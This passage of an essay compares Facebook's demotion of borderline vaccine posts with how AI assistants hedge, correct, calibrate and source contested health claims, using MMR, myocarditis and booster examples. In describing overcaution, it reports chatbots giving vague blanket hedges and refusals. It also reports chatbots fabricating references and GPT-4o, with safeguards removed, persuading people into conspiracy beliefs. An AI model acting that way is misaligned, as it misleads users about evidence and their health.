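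Most importantly, an assistant can reply to a doubt. When Facebook demoted a worried comment about side effects, it left the worry unanswered, and its neutral labels gave everyone the same general statement. An assistant can tell the person asking how often the side effect occurs, whom it mostly affects and which symptoms to watch for. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want an AI system to be able to explain why a debate exists, for instance because data are lacking, and to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it. The first ability is needed for the booster question and the second for the MMR question.

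Finally, Facebook could use demotion to offset the extra reach that its own ranking gave alarming posts. An assistant may not have that problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time spent without benefit. If OpenAI keeps to this, there is less distortion to correct. But an assistant can introduce its own distortion by flattering people who already believe a claim, a risk that Marchal and colleagues raise.

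### What they have in common

A feed and an assistant both have to put something first, and many readers presumably pay most attention to the opening of an answer, as they do to the top of a feed. An assistant that uses retrieval must also favour some sources over others, and Marchal and colleagues say that the way current models weigh conflicting sources is largely opaque. They warn that AI systems could marginalise non-mainstream knowledge, as search engines can. They also imagine a future assistant that decides some information is too distressing for a particular user. Facebook made a similar decision for all its users when it included true but shocking stories in Tier 2.

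An assistant, like a platform's feed, applies one policy to a huge number of people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in twenty of them asked about vaccines in a given week, 60 million people would get an answer, more than the number of views the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death received. So a small change in how a model describes side effects could matter as much as a change to a major platform's feed.

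An assistant's policy may be harder to define than Facebook's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh, so that it can use judgement where rules would fail. This should help with questions that nobody foresaw. But critics could object to particular categories once Facebook's tiers leaked, and they have less to object to in advance when a model makes a new judgement in each conversation.

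A feed and an assistant can both mislead people without telling them anything false. A feed full of true stories about bad reactions makes those reactions seem common, and an answer that gives only reassuring facts makes them seem impossible. In 2025 OpenAI listed "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might improperly steer a user. It also treated deliberately withholding information as lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding.

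Assistants already vary their caution when answering questions about some contested material. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined how models from Western and Chinese companies answer questions about books that people have tried to ban or restrict. The models mostly adjusted their warnings and hedges to the type of book rather than refusing, and how much they adjusted depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. If models treat vaccine questions the same way, two people with the same worry could get different amounts of caution because they worded it differently.

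### A working definition

As an illustration, we could say that a claim's reach through an assistant depends on how many answers mention it, how prominently, and with how much endorsement. If every answer to a question treats the claim in the same way, then:

reach = *N* × *m* × *p* × *e*

Here *N* is the number of answers, and *m* is 1 if they mention the claim and 0 if they don't. Prominence, *p*, runs from 0 for a claim that readers will miss to 1 for one that opens the answer. Endorsement, *e*, runs from 0 if the assistant calls the claim false to 1 if it states it as fact.

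Suppose that 10,000 people ask whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The scores below are invented.

| What the assistant does | *m* | *p* | *e* | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that it does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Presents two sides as equally supported | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Adds at the end that some parents suspect a link | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 600 |
| Opens by saying that it doesn't, and explains why | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
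| Declines to answer | 0 | – | – | 0 |

A correction and a refusal both reduce the claim's reach to zero, but only the correction tells the parent anything. Reducing reach made some sense as a goal for Facebook, which could do little to answer a reader's doubts. It would be a poor goal for an assistant, because a refusal would meet it as well as a good answer would.

Low reach would be an even worse goal for a true claim. If 10,000 people ask whether mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, the right answer opens by saying that they can, so the claim should reach nearly all 10,000. People also need to know that the condition is rare, and a measure of one claim's reach doesn't capture whether they were told that.

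The definition also leaves out resharing, because people seldom share the answers an assistant gives them. Reductions in reach therefore don't compound as they can on a platform. If an assistant mentions a claim in half as many answers, it only halves the claim's reach. The exception is text that the user plans to publish.

### Matching the levers

Each of the platforms' main tools has a rough counterpart in an assistant.

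| Platform lever | Nearest assistant lever | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a post lower in the feed | Rank a source lower in retrieval | A user can scroll down a feed but may never see the sources an assistant passed over |
| Stop recommending a post | Don't volunteer a claim | The user may need a true warning that they didn't think to ask for |
| Label a post | Hedge or correct a claim | A label leaves the original post intact, but a hedge changes the answer itself |
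| Remove a post | Refuse to answer | Removal affects everyone on the platform, but a refusal affects one conversation |

Facebook's policy on borderline vaccine posts was mainly to rank them lower, so the nearest equivalents for an assistant are choosing which sources to use and deciding which claims to bring up unasked. None of the platform levers in the table closely matches leaving a claim out of an answer to someone who asked about it. People who write about platforms and AI would probably disagree most about that case.

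### The argument from amplification

Platforms defended demotion by arguing that they had more responsibility for what they promoted than for what they stored. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the legal scholar Daphne Keller calls this a popular line of reasoning and quotes DiResta's slogan for it, "Free speech is not the same as free reach." Keller agrees that private companies may host a post without promoting it, but doubts that the distinction helps lawmakers. US courts apply the same strict test to a law that makes lawful speech harder to find as to a law that bans it.

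This argument is about platforms, but someone could extend it to assistants. People would remain free to make a contested claim elsewhere, and an AI company would have no duty to help spread it.

The distinction between hosting and amplifying gives a sensible result for the MMR question. The assistant has to mention the autism claim because the user asked about it, but it can say that the claim is false. Any policy of answering accurately would lead to the same answer, though, so the distinction adds little.

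The result is much worse for questions about myocarditis. An assistant that followed Facebook in limiting true claims that might discourage vaccination would play down a real side effect to someone who had asked about it. It would also take sides on the booster question.

The premise also fits assistants badly. Platforms could accept less responsibility for the posts they stored because users had written them, but an AI company's own assistant writes its answers. If companies are responsible for what they amplify, an AI company is responsible for everything its assistant tells people, including reassurance that turns out to be wrong.

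### The argument from withholding

One could instead argue that the precedent does not apply, because withholding information from someone who has asked for it is closer to removal than to demotion. OpenAI came close to this view in 2025, when it wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" and listed concealing relevant facts among the ways a model could improperly steer a user. In a passage about confidential instructions, it preferred an open refusal to a lie of omission. By that standard, silently leaving out a relevant claim may look milder than declining to answer, but it is worse.

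OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement for the earlier Model Spec in October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. According to the new version, a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

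Others have reached similar conclusions by looking at law and human rights. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* cites Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who argued in 2024 that AI companies' moderation policies fell short of international human rights standards. It also notes that other researchers and journalists have the opposite worry, that chatbots have too few limits on conspiracy theories and self-harm.

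*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, who, like lawyers and trustees, are legally required to act in good faith for someone else. The law does not currently impose this duty on assistants, but if it did, they would have to disclose conflicts of interest. A company that told its assistant to play down side effects in order to raise vaccination rates would arguably have such a conflict, because it would be putting a public goal ahead of the person asking.

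This view works well on all three sample questions when the user asks them directly. The assistant can still reject the autism claim, because disagreeing with a claim is different from withholding it. It has to tell the user about myocarditis and how rare it is, and to give the case for and against the booster.

But not every omission resembles removal, since a 200-word answer leaves out nearly everything written about vaccines. OpenAI allowed for this by counting an omission as a lie only if the model made it deliberately and the missing information would have changed the user's understanding. It also wanted models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence it is, which is a kind of ranking.

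### A narrower precedent

A compromise would apply the precedent only where an assistant behaves like a platform, as when it raises a claim nobody asked about, chooses among sources, or produces text for wide distribution. No author seems to have argued for exactly this position, but some have drawn the distinctions behind it. Gillespie describes how platforms separate what users asked for from what the platforms presented to them. Keller distinguishes "pull" features, such as search results, from "push" features, such as recommended videos, although she counts both as amplification.

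Suppose a parent asks when a child should have the MMR vaccine. The assistant can give the schedule without mentioning autism, much as YouTube could stop recommending a video without deleting it. If the assistant volunteered that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, it might introduce the idea to parents who had never heard it. If the parent then asked about autism, the assistant would answer in full. Similarly, when someone asks for a list of clinics offering boosters, the assistant can provide it without debating whether to have one.

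Choosing sources less obviously belongs here, because the user has asked a question and may never learn which sources the assistant passed over. It is included because the assistant has to rely on some documents more than others, so the useful question is how it should decide.

Mass-produced text is the closest match to a feed. If a campaigner asks for 500 comments claiming that vaccines cause autism, the people who read them will not have asked for them, and some may pass them on. Much of the original case for demotion then applies.

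Myocarditis shows why this compromise needs a limit. A 19-year-old man might ask an assistant to book him an mRNA booster without asking about side effects. Because of his age and sex, the risk of myocarditis is more relevant to him than to most people. An assistant that never volunteered discouraging claims would book the appointment without mentioning the risk, and he would have no way of knowing that it had left anything out.

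A better rule would let an assistant stay silent about a false claim that nobody has raised, but require it to volunteer a true one that could reasonably affect the person's decision. Facebook's test doesn't separate the two, because both claims might discourage vaccination. The assistant would still have to judge whether a rare side effect is worth mentioning to this man, and word the warning carefully, because a bare mention of heart inflammation could frighten him more than the risk justifies.

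## How an answer should state a contested claim: confidence, hedging and correction

When Facebook demoted a post, readers could not tell from its lower position how likely the post was to be true. An assistant that mentions a contested claim always expresses some degree of confidence in it, because a sentence with no qualification expresses certainty. To judge whether an answer is too confident or not confident enough, we need a way to compare its confidence with the facts.

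### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true. If about 70 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level.

A common way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

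Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. If the claim is false, an assistant that gives it a 1% chance of being true scores 0.0001, one that gives it 50% scores 0.25, and one that gives it 99% scores about 0.98.

Now suppose that a proportion *r* of some group of claims is true, and that the assistant gives every claim in the group the same probability *q*. Its average score is:

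*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The last term, *r*(1 − *r*), reflects how uncertain the claims are, and changing *q* can't reduce it. The term (*q* − *r*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong level of confidence.

| Group of claims | Says 1% | Says 50% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: 1 in 100 is true | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Open: 50 in 100 are true | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

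Giving the settled claims a probability of 50% adds a penalty of (0.50 − 0.01)² = 0.24, the same as giving the open claims a probability of 99%, (0.99 − 0.50)² = 0.24. By this measure, hedging on a settled claim is as bad as false certainty about an open one.

If 80 claims in 100 are settled and 20 are open, an assistant that matches its confidence to each group scores about 0.06, where lower is better. An assistant that says 50% about everything always scores 0.25, though this may still appeal to a cautious company because it rules out disasters.

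The Brier score has limits for judging medical answers. It penalizes doubt and overconfidence equally, although one may do far more harm than the other in a particular case. It also can't score answers about what someone should do, because there is no fact to compare them with. A third limit is that assistants mostly express confidence in words. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to prefer phrases such as "I think" and "it might be" to percentages unless someone asked for numbers. Most people probably find those phrases easier to read, but anyone testing the model's calibration has to guess what probability "might" stands for.

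The same document ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order if we treat a confident answer as 100% confidence, a hedge as 70% and no answer as 50%. The five scores are 0, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 1.

### Three sample answers

Confidence in a claim is different from the size of the risk it describes. We can be almost certain both that something happens and that it happens rarely. The sample answers below treat the two separately.

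**Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?**

> No. Studies covering more than a million children have found no link. In one study of over 650,000 Danish children, those who had the vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who hadn't. The idea spread after a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal later retracted. Parents often first notice signs of autism around the age when children have their first dose, which can make the two seem connected.

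The Danish study, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), found that vaccinated children received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%. The study also found no increase among children whose siblings had autism. This matters because people who give up the general claim sometimes argue that the vaccine harms only susceptible children.

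No study can prove that the risk from any medicine or food is exactly zero, so an answer that mentioned this only for the MMR vaccine would suggest a doubt that the evidence doesn't support. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to dispute the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, but it presented no new study linking the MMR vaccine to autism.

The last sentence of the sample answer helps correct the claim. A parent who noticed a change in their child soon after the injection isn't being foolish, and a bare "no" doesn't explain what they noticed.

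**Can mRNA COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?**

> Yes, COVID-19 vaccines can cause heart inflammation, but they rarely do. It mostly affects males from about 12 to 24, usually within a week of a dose. For the 2023–24 vaccines, US regulators estimated about 27 cases per million doses in that group, or 1 in 37,000. Among everyone under 65, it was about 8 per million. Most people recover quickly, though heart scans can look abnormal for months, and doctors don't yet know whether that matters. Chest pain, shortness of breath or a pounding heartbeat after a dose needs prompt medical attention.

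The rates come from the warning that the US Food and Drug Administration required on vaccine labels in June 2025. They cover cases in the first week after vaccination and include pericarditis, an inflammation of the lining around the heart.

"Rarely" describes how often the side effect occurs, so it is not a hedge here. The answer expresses doubt only about the abnormal heart scans, where doctors are unsure.

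The right number also depends on who is asking. In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) counted about 106 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among males aged 16 and 17. That is roughly 1 in 9,400, or four times the newer figure for young males. The older figure would mislead someone having a booster now, just as the newer one would have misled a teenage boy having a second dose in 2021.

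For most people, COVID-19 carries a higher risk of myocarditis than the vaccines do, but this is not true of every group. *Risk of Myocarditis After Sequential Doses of COVID-19 Vaccine and SARS-CoV-2 Infection by Age and Sex* (Patone, Mei and colleagues, 2022) estimated 97 extra cases per million men under 40 in England after a second dose of the Moderna vaccine, against 16 per million after a positive test. An assistant that gave every young man the common reassurance that infection is riskier would sometimes mislead the people with most reason to ask.

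**Should a healthy young adult have a yearly COVID-19 booster?**

> It depends on how you weigh small risks and benefits. A booster lowers your chance of catching COVID-19 for a few months. But your risk of severe illness is already low, so the booster can't lower it by much. You may feel unwell for a day or two, and there is a very small risk of heart inflammation, mainly for young men. Experts disagree about whether the benefit justifies a yearly dose for people like you. A dose may be more worthwhile if you live with someone frail or can't easily take a week off sick. Does either apply to you?

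This answer is less definite than the other two, and a modest change in one uncertain estimate can reverse the balance. As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 in every million healthy men in their early twenties would go to hospital with COVID-19 in a given season, and that a booster prevents 40% of these stays. It would then prevent 16 stays per million, fewer than the 27 cases of heart inflammation. If 100 per million would go to hospital instead, the booster would prevent 40 stays, more than the 27 cases.

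For a woman of the same age, the risk of myocarditis is much lower, so the comparison is more likely to favour the booster. Even with perfect numbers, someone would still have to decide how a hospital stay compares with a case of myocarditis, and how much a week of ordinary illness matters. An assistant can explain these choices but can't make them for the user.

### One hedge for all three

A cautious developer might prefer one reply that seems safe for any disputed medical question, such as "The evidence is mixed and experts disagree, so please speak to your doctor."

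| Question | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|
| MMR and autism | Suggests a doubt that the evidence doesn't support |
| mRNA vaccines and myocarditis | Treats an established side effect as disputed and gives no idea of its size |
| Yearly booster | Is true, but doesn't explain what experts disagree about |

When a parent asks about autism, the hedge makes the vaccine sound more dangerous than it is, and when a young man asks about his heart, it may make the evidence of harm sound weaker than it is. A company that adopted the hedge to stay neutral would therefore mislead both.

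If the same sentence follows every answer, users learn nothing from it and will probably stop reading it. Meta's neutral COVID-19 labels had a similar weakness, which may be why they made no significant difference in the company's own test.

An assistant may misjudge what is settled, which is a reasonable argument for hedging more than the evidence seems to require. Facebook made this mistake when it treated the laboratory-leak theory as false. But that was a new question with little direct evidence, whereas researchers have studied MMR and autism for more than two decades. The possibility of error is a good reason to be less confident about questions like the laboratory leak, but not about whether MMR causes autism.

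### How chatbots performed in tests

The argument against hedging everything assumes that an assistant is usually right when it sounds sure. An audit in *BMJ Open* raises doubts about this. Nicholas Tiller led the audit, which was published on 14 April 2026, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions, ten on each of five subjects, to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. The raters paid particular attention to false balance, which meant giving scientific and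 unscientific claims equal standing whatever the evidence.

Raters judged 49.6% of the chatbot answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Answers to questions with a fixed set of replies were much better. This suggests that a chatbot may reject a false claim when asked about it directly, yet include a similar claim when asked for several suggestions.

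Vaccines were among the subjects chatbots answered best. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives average scores (lower is better) of −2.57 for vaccines and −2.12 for cancer, compared with +4.35 for nutrition. One possible reason is that health bodies and fact-checkers have published many direct replies to vaccine rumours, and models were trained on them. The headline figure of half the answers being poor is therefore too pessimistic for vaccine questions.

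The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and neither concerned vaccines. The chatbots answered nearly everything else confidently, with few caveats. They failed people far more often by giving a poor answer in a confident tone than by refusing to answer.

A chatbot that states every claim with 95% confidence would get a better Brier score by hedging every claim at 50% if more than about 27% of its claims are false. If half are false, its score would be about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by hedging. But the audit doesn't show that half of the chatbots' claims were false, because it rated whole answers, and an answer could lose marks for being incomplete.

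The researchers also wrote their questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but they acknowledge it may overstate how often ordinary users get a problematic answer. A study by Draelos and others used questions of the kind patients ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the study found problematic answers in 21.6% of cases for Claude and 43.2% for Meta's Llama, with other models in between, and rated between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe.

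Tiller's models are very old by the standards of the field. Tests of newer ones are more encouraging, although they cover less contested subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight (18%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four chatbots. Since most answers contain many statements, the share of false statements must have been much lower than 18%.

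References may have improved less. Tiller and colleagues found that no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of sources. In the rosacea study, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were fabricated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A fabricated reference creates false confidence by making a claim look better supported than it is. This is particularly harmful on a contested subject, where a doubtful reader who looks up the study and finds nothing has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

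### How hedges and disclaimers affect readers

A hedge helps only if people respond to it sensibly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

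The improvement seems to have come from people relying less on the system's wrong answers. The same hedge on a right answer should make people's answers worse, because they would rely on it less. Suppose people follow an assistant's answer 80% of the time, and a hedge reduces this to 60%. When they don't follow it, they guess, and are right half the time.

| How often the assistant is right | Users right, without a hedge | Users right, with a hedge |
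|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 38% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |

Whether a hedge helps or harms users depends on whether their own guesses are more accurate than the assistant's answers. Any good assistant should be right almost every time on the MMR question, so a hedge there can only make users less accurate.

People also judge an answer's confidence by more than its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that users tended to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users became better at judging which answers to believe. A long, fluent answer about boosters might therefore sound more certain than the evidence allows, even if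 it includes all the right caveats.

Unlike a hedge, a disclaimer leaves the claim unchanged and warns the reader about the speaker, usually by pointing out that an AI is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025.

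Whether this is a loss depends on what the disclaimers told people. "I am not a doctor" applies to every answer an assistant gives, so it can't help anyone tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. Advice about when to get help is more useful. In a 2025 OpenAI example about someone who feels dizzy on standing up, the recommended answer explains the likely cause, then advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. OpenAI marked an answer that gave only a diagnosis as a violation. In a similar example about investments, it also marked down a reply that opened with a disclaimer and gave little else. The list of symptoms in the myocarditis answer above also tells people when to get help.

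### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The 2025 Model Spec said that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should do so more explicitly if a mistake could cause serious harm. By this rule, the myocarditis answer should mention the abnormal heart scans, because a young man might reasonably take them into account. The MMR answer doesn't need to mention that zero risk can't be proved, because that shouldn't change what any parent does. The Model Spec also warned against "false neutrality" on questions that have no valid opposing view.

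The October 2026 version keeps the general idea. Newsroom America reports that honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default but may take a side when asked, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A reader of the booster answer could therefore ask which way the model leans and get a reply. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so these rules describe an aim, and tests are still necessary.

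Anthropic wants its Claude models to be truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. Telling a user that the evidence on MMR is mixed would be a clear case. Anthropic also regards excessive caution as a risk as real as harm or dishonesty. In its constitution, it asks Claude to be reticent mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The booster question roughly fits the first description, and the MMR question fits the second.

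The two companies' rules agree on most of this, and neither would let a model hedge every answer equally. They leave the model to recognise which kind of question it is answering. That is the hard part, because a rule to speak plainly about clear evidence doesn't help a model that misjudges which evidence is clear.

OpenAI's 2025 version also limited how far a model should go in correcting users. The model could explain that a theory had no evidence behind it, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that the claim contradicts the scientific consensus but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That restraint seems right for the shape of the Earth, where the user's mistake harms nobody, but less obviously right for a parent who insists that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because the child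 bears the risk of measles.

### Trials of conversations with an AI

The most relevant trial of whether an assistant could persuade that parent concerns a different vaccine, which protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and other cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Their children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

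The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups. One group saw no message, and another read official health material from their own country for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and given it the parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child. In one group the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and in the other it kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

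The table gives the immediate effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference from the no-message group divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Group | Immediate effect on intention (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official health material | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

Judging from the spread of the scores, 0.48 is roughly 12 points on the 100-point scale. That is a large change for a three-minute conversation, but after 45 days, parents who had talked to either chatbot were no more inclined to vaccinate than those who had seen nothing. The official material still had a modest effect. None of the groups reported more vaccinations, although 45 days is a short time to arrange one.

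The chatbots did no better than a few hundred words of standard text, even though they could reply to each parent's main objection. The shorter, friendlier style may even have done worse, perhaps because it conveyed less than half as many words of information. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 81% of parents in those groups answered the question on intentions immediately afterwards, compared with 87% of those given the official material and 90% of those given nothing.

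The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbots because the researchers paid parents to spend three minutes on the official material, which few people would do by choice. An assistant reaches people when they have a question. The trial shows that a chatbot is no more persuasive than the official material once someone is paying attention, but not which would get more attention in ordinary life.

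An earlier experiment on conspiracy theories found a more lasting effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and none false.

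These results are compatible with those on HPV. Costello and colleagues measured belief in a factual claim, while Sehgal and colleagues measured a plan to vaccinate, which also depends on cost, time and the child's wishes. And because the conspiracy experiment compared the AI with an unrelated chat, we can't tell from it whether a good article on the same theory would have worked as well. The HPV trial suggests an article might have. On the evidence so far, an assistant that answers a parent's question about autism with specific facts could well change the parent's beliefs, but we shouldn't count on it to affect whether the parent vaccinates.

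### Informing and steering

The methods that correct a false belief can also create one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the AI more highly when it promoted the theory.

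Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the training and instructions that most increased their persuasiveness also made their claims less accurate. A health agency that tuned an assistant to raise vaccination rates might therefore unintentionally make it exaggerate.

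Someone who cares most about public health might reply that an assistant can steer people towards a vaccine without exaggerating, and that this helps them when the vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers. Few people object when doctors recommend vaccines. But a patient knows that the doctor is making a recommendation and can get a second opinion from someone with different views. An assistant gives the same push to hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will not know that anyone chose its direction. The same company could push the other way under a different government or owner.

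OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, allows a model to raise consequences that the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. For the parent who insists on the autism claim, this would allow the assistant to mention the risk of measles to the child as new and relevant information, but not to keep changing tactics until the parent gave in.

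The later conspiracy study gives some reason to hope that informing people is also the safer policy. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Requiring accuracy therefore limits harmful persuasion more than useful persuasion, at least for claims that are plainly false. It protects people less when true statements can mislead, as they did in the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death, so in those cases the assistant also has to supply the missing rate or context.

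The choice between informing and steering affects what researchers should measure. In the HPV trial, a parent who came to understand the vaccine's benefits and risks and still declined it would have counted as a failure. To test an assistant that aims to inform, researchers could instead ask parents to estimate those benefits and risks before and after the conversation, and score their estimates against the evidence. They could also use the Brier score here, applied to the parent's confidence instead of the assistant's.

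## Which sources an assistant trusts when health authorities disagree

An assistant can match its confidence to the evidence only if it has good evidence. For many health questions, it gets that evidence through retrieval, a search for outside documents. A company can keep a poor health page out of the answer during that search, which is the closest an assistant comes to ranking a post lower in a feed.

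### From question to citation

Products differ, but retrieval usually has five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search and turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search system gathers candidate pages, either by matching the words of the query or by comparing meanings, which it represents as lists of numbers.
3. The system ranks the candidates by relevance, and often by how trustworthy it considers each source.
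4. It selects a few of the top pages and adds passages from them to the text the model works from.
5. The model writes its answer and attaches citations.

A company can use a list of blocked or approved sites to exclude a site at the second step, or it can lower the site's rank at the third. It can also train the model to give some passages less weight when writing an answer.

Suppose a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the system scores each page by multiplying its relevance by a trust weight, then keeps the three highest-scoring pages.

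| Page | Relevance | Trust | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine campaign group | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.29 | No |
| CDC | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Parents' forum | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 | No |
| Paediatricians' society | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Danish study of MMR and autism | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | Yes |

The campaign group's page matches the question best, but its low trust weight moves it from first place to last. On Facebook, a user could still scroll down to a demoted post. Here the model gets only the top three pages, so the last two contribute nothing to the answer. A ranking penalty can therefore have the same effect on an answer as blocking the page, although anyone can still visit it.

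The trust weight in this example depends only on the site, so if the CDC rewrote its page to argue the opposite, the page would still come first.

### What companies disclose about trusted health sources

Search companies have long favoured established health sources, as YouTube does in vaccine searches. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results set a stricter standard for pages that could affect someone's health. These ratings don't directly change a page's ranking, but Google uses them to check how well its ranking software works.

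AI developers have published less about how their assistants choose sources, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from the answers. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, tracked how several chatbots referred to public health agencies. In 2023, ChatGPT named the CDC or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only when asked about COVID-19 or vaccines. For most other health claims, it suggested consulting trusted sources without naming any.

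The US government's own chatbot, America.gov, has a much stricter policy. Gounder reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) that it opened in September 2026 promising "simple answers only from official government sources". This is the simplest kind of approved list, and it excludes campaign groups and forums, but also medical societies and foreign health agencies, unless an official source mentions them.

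Users can also tell an assistant which sources to trust. Consumer Reports advises telling a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. That is sensible for most health questions, but on vaccines and autism, a leading US government website now contradicts the medical institutions and the journal studies.

### Tests of citations and false documents

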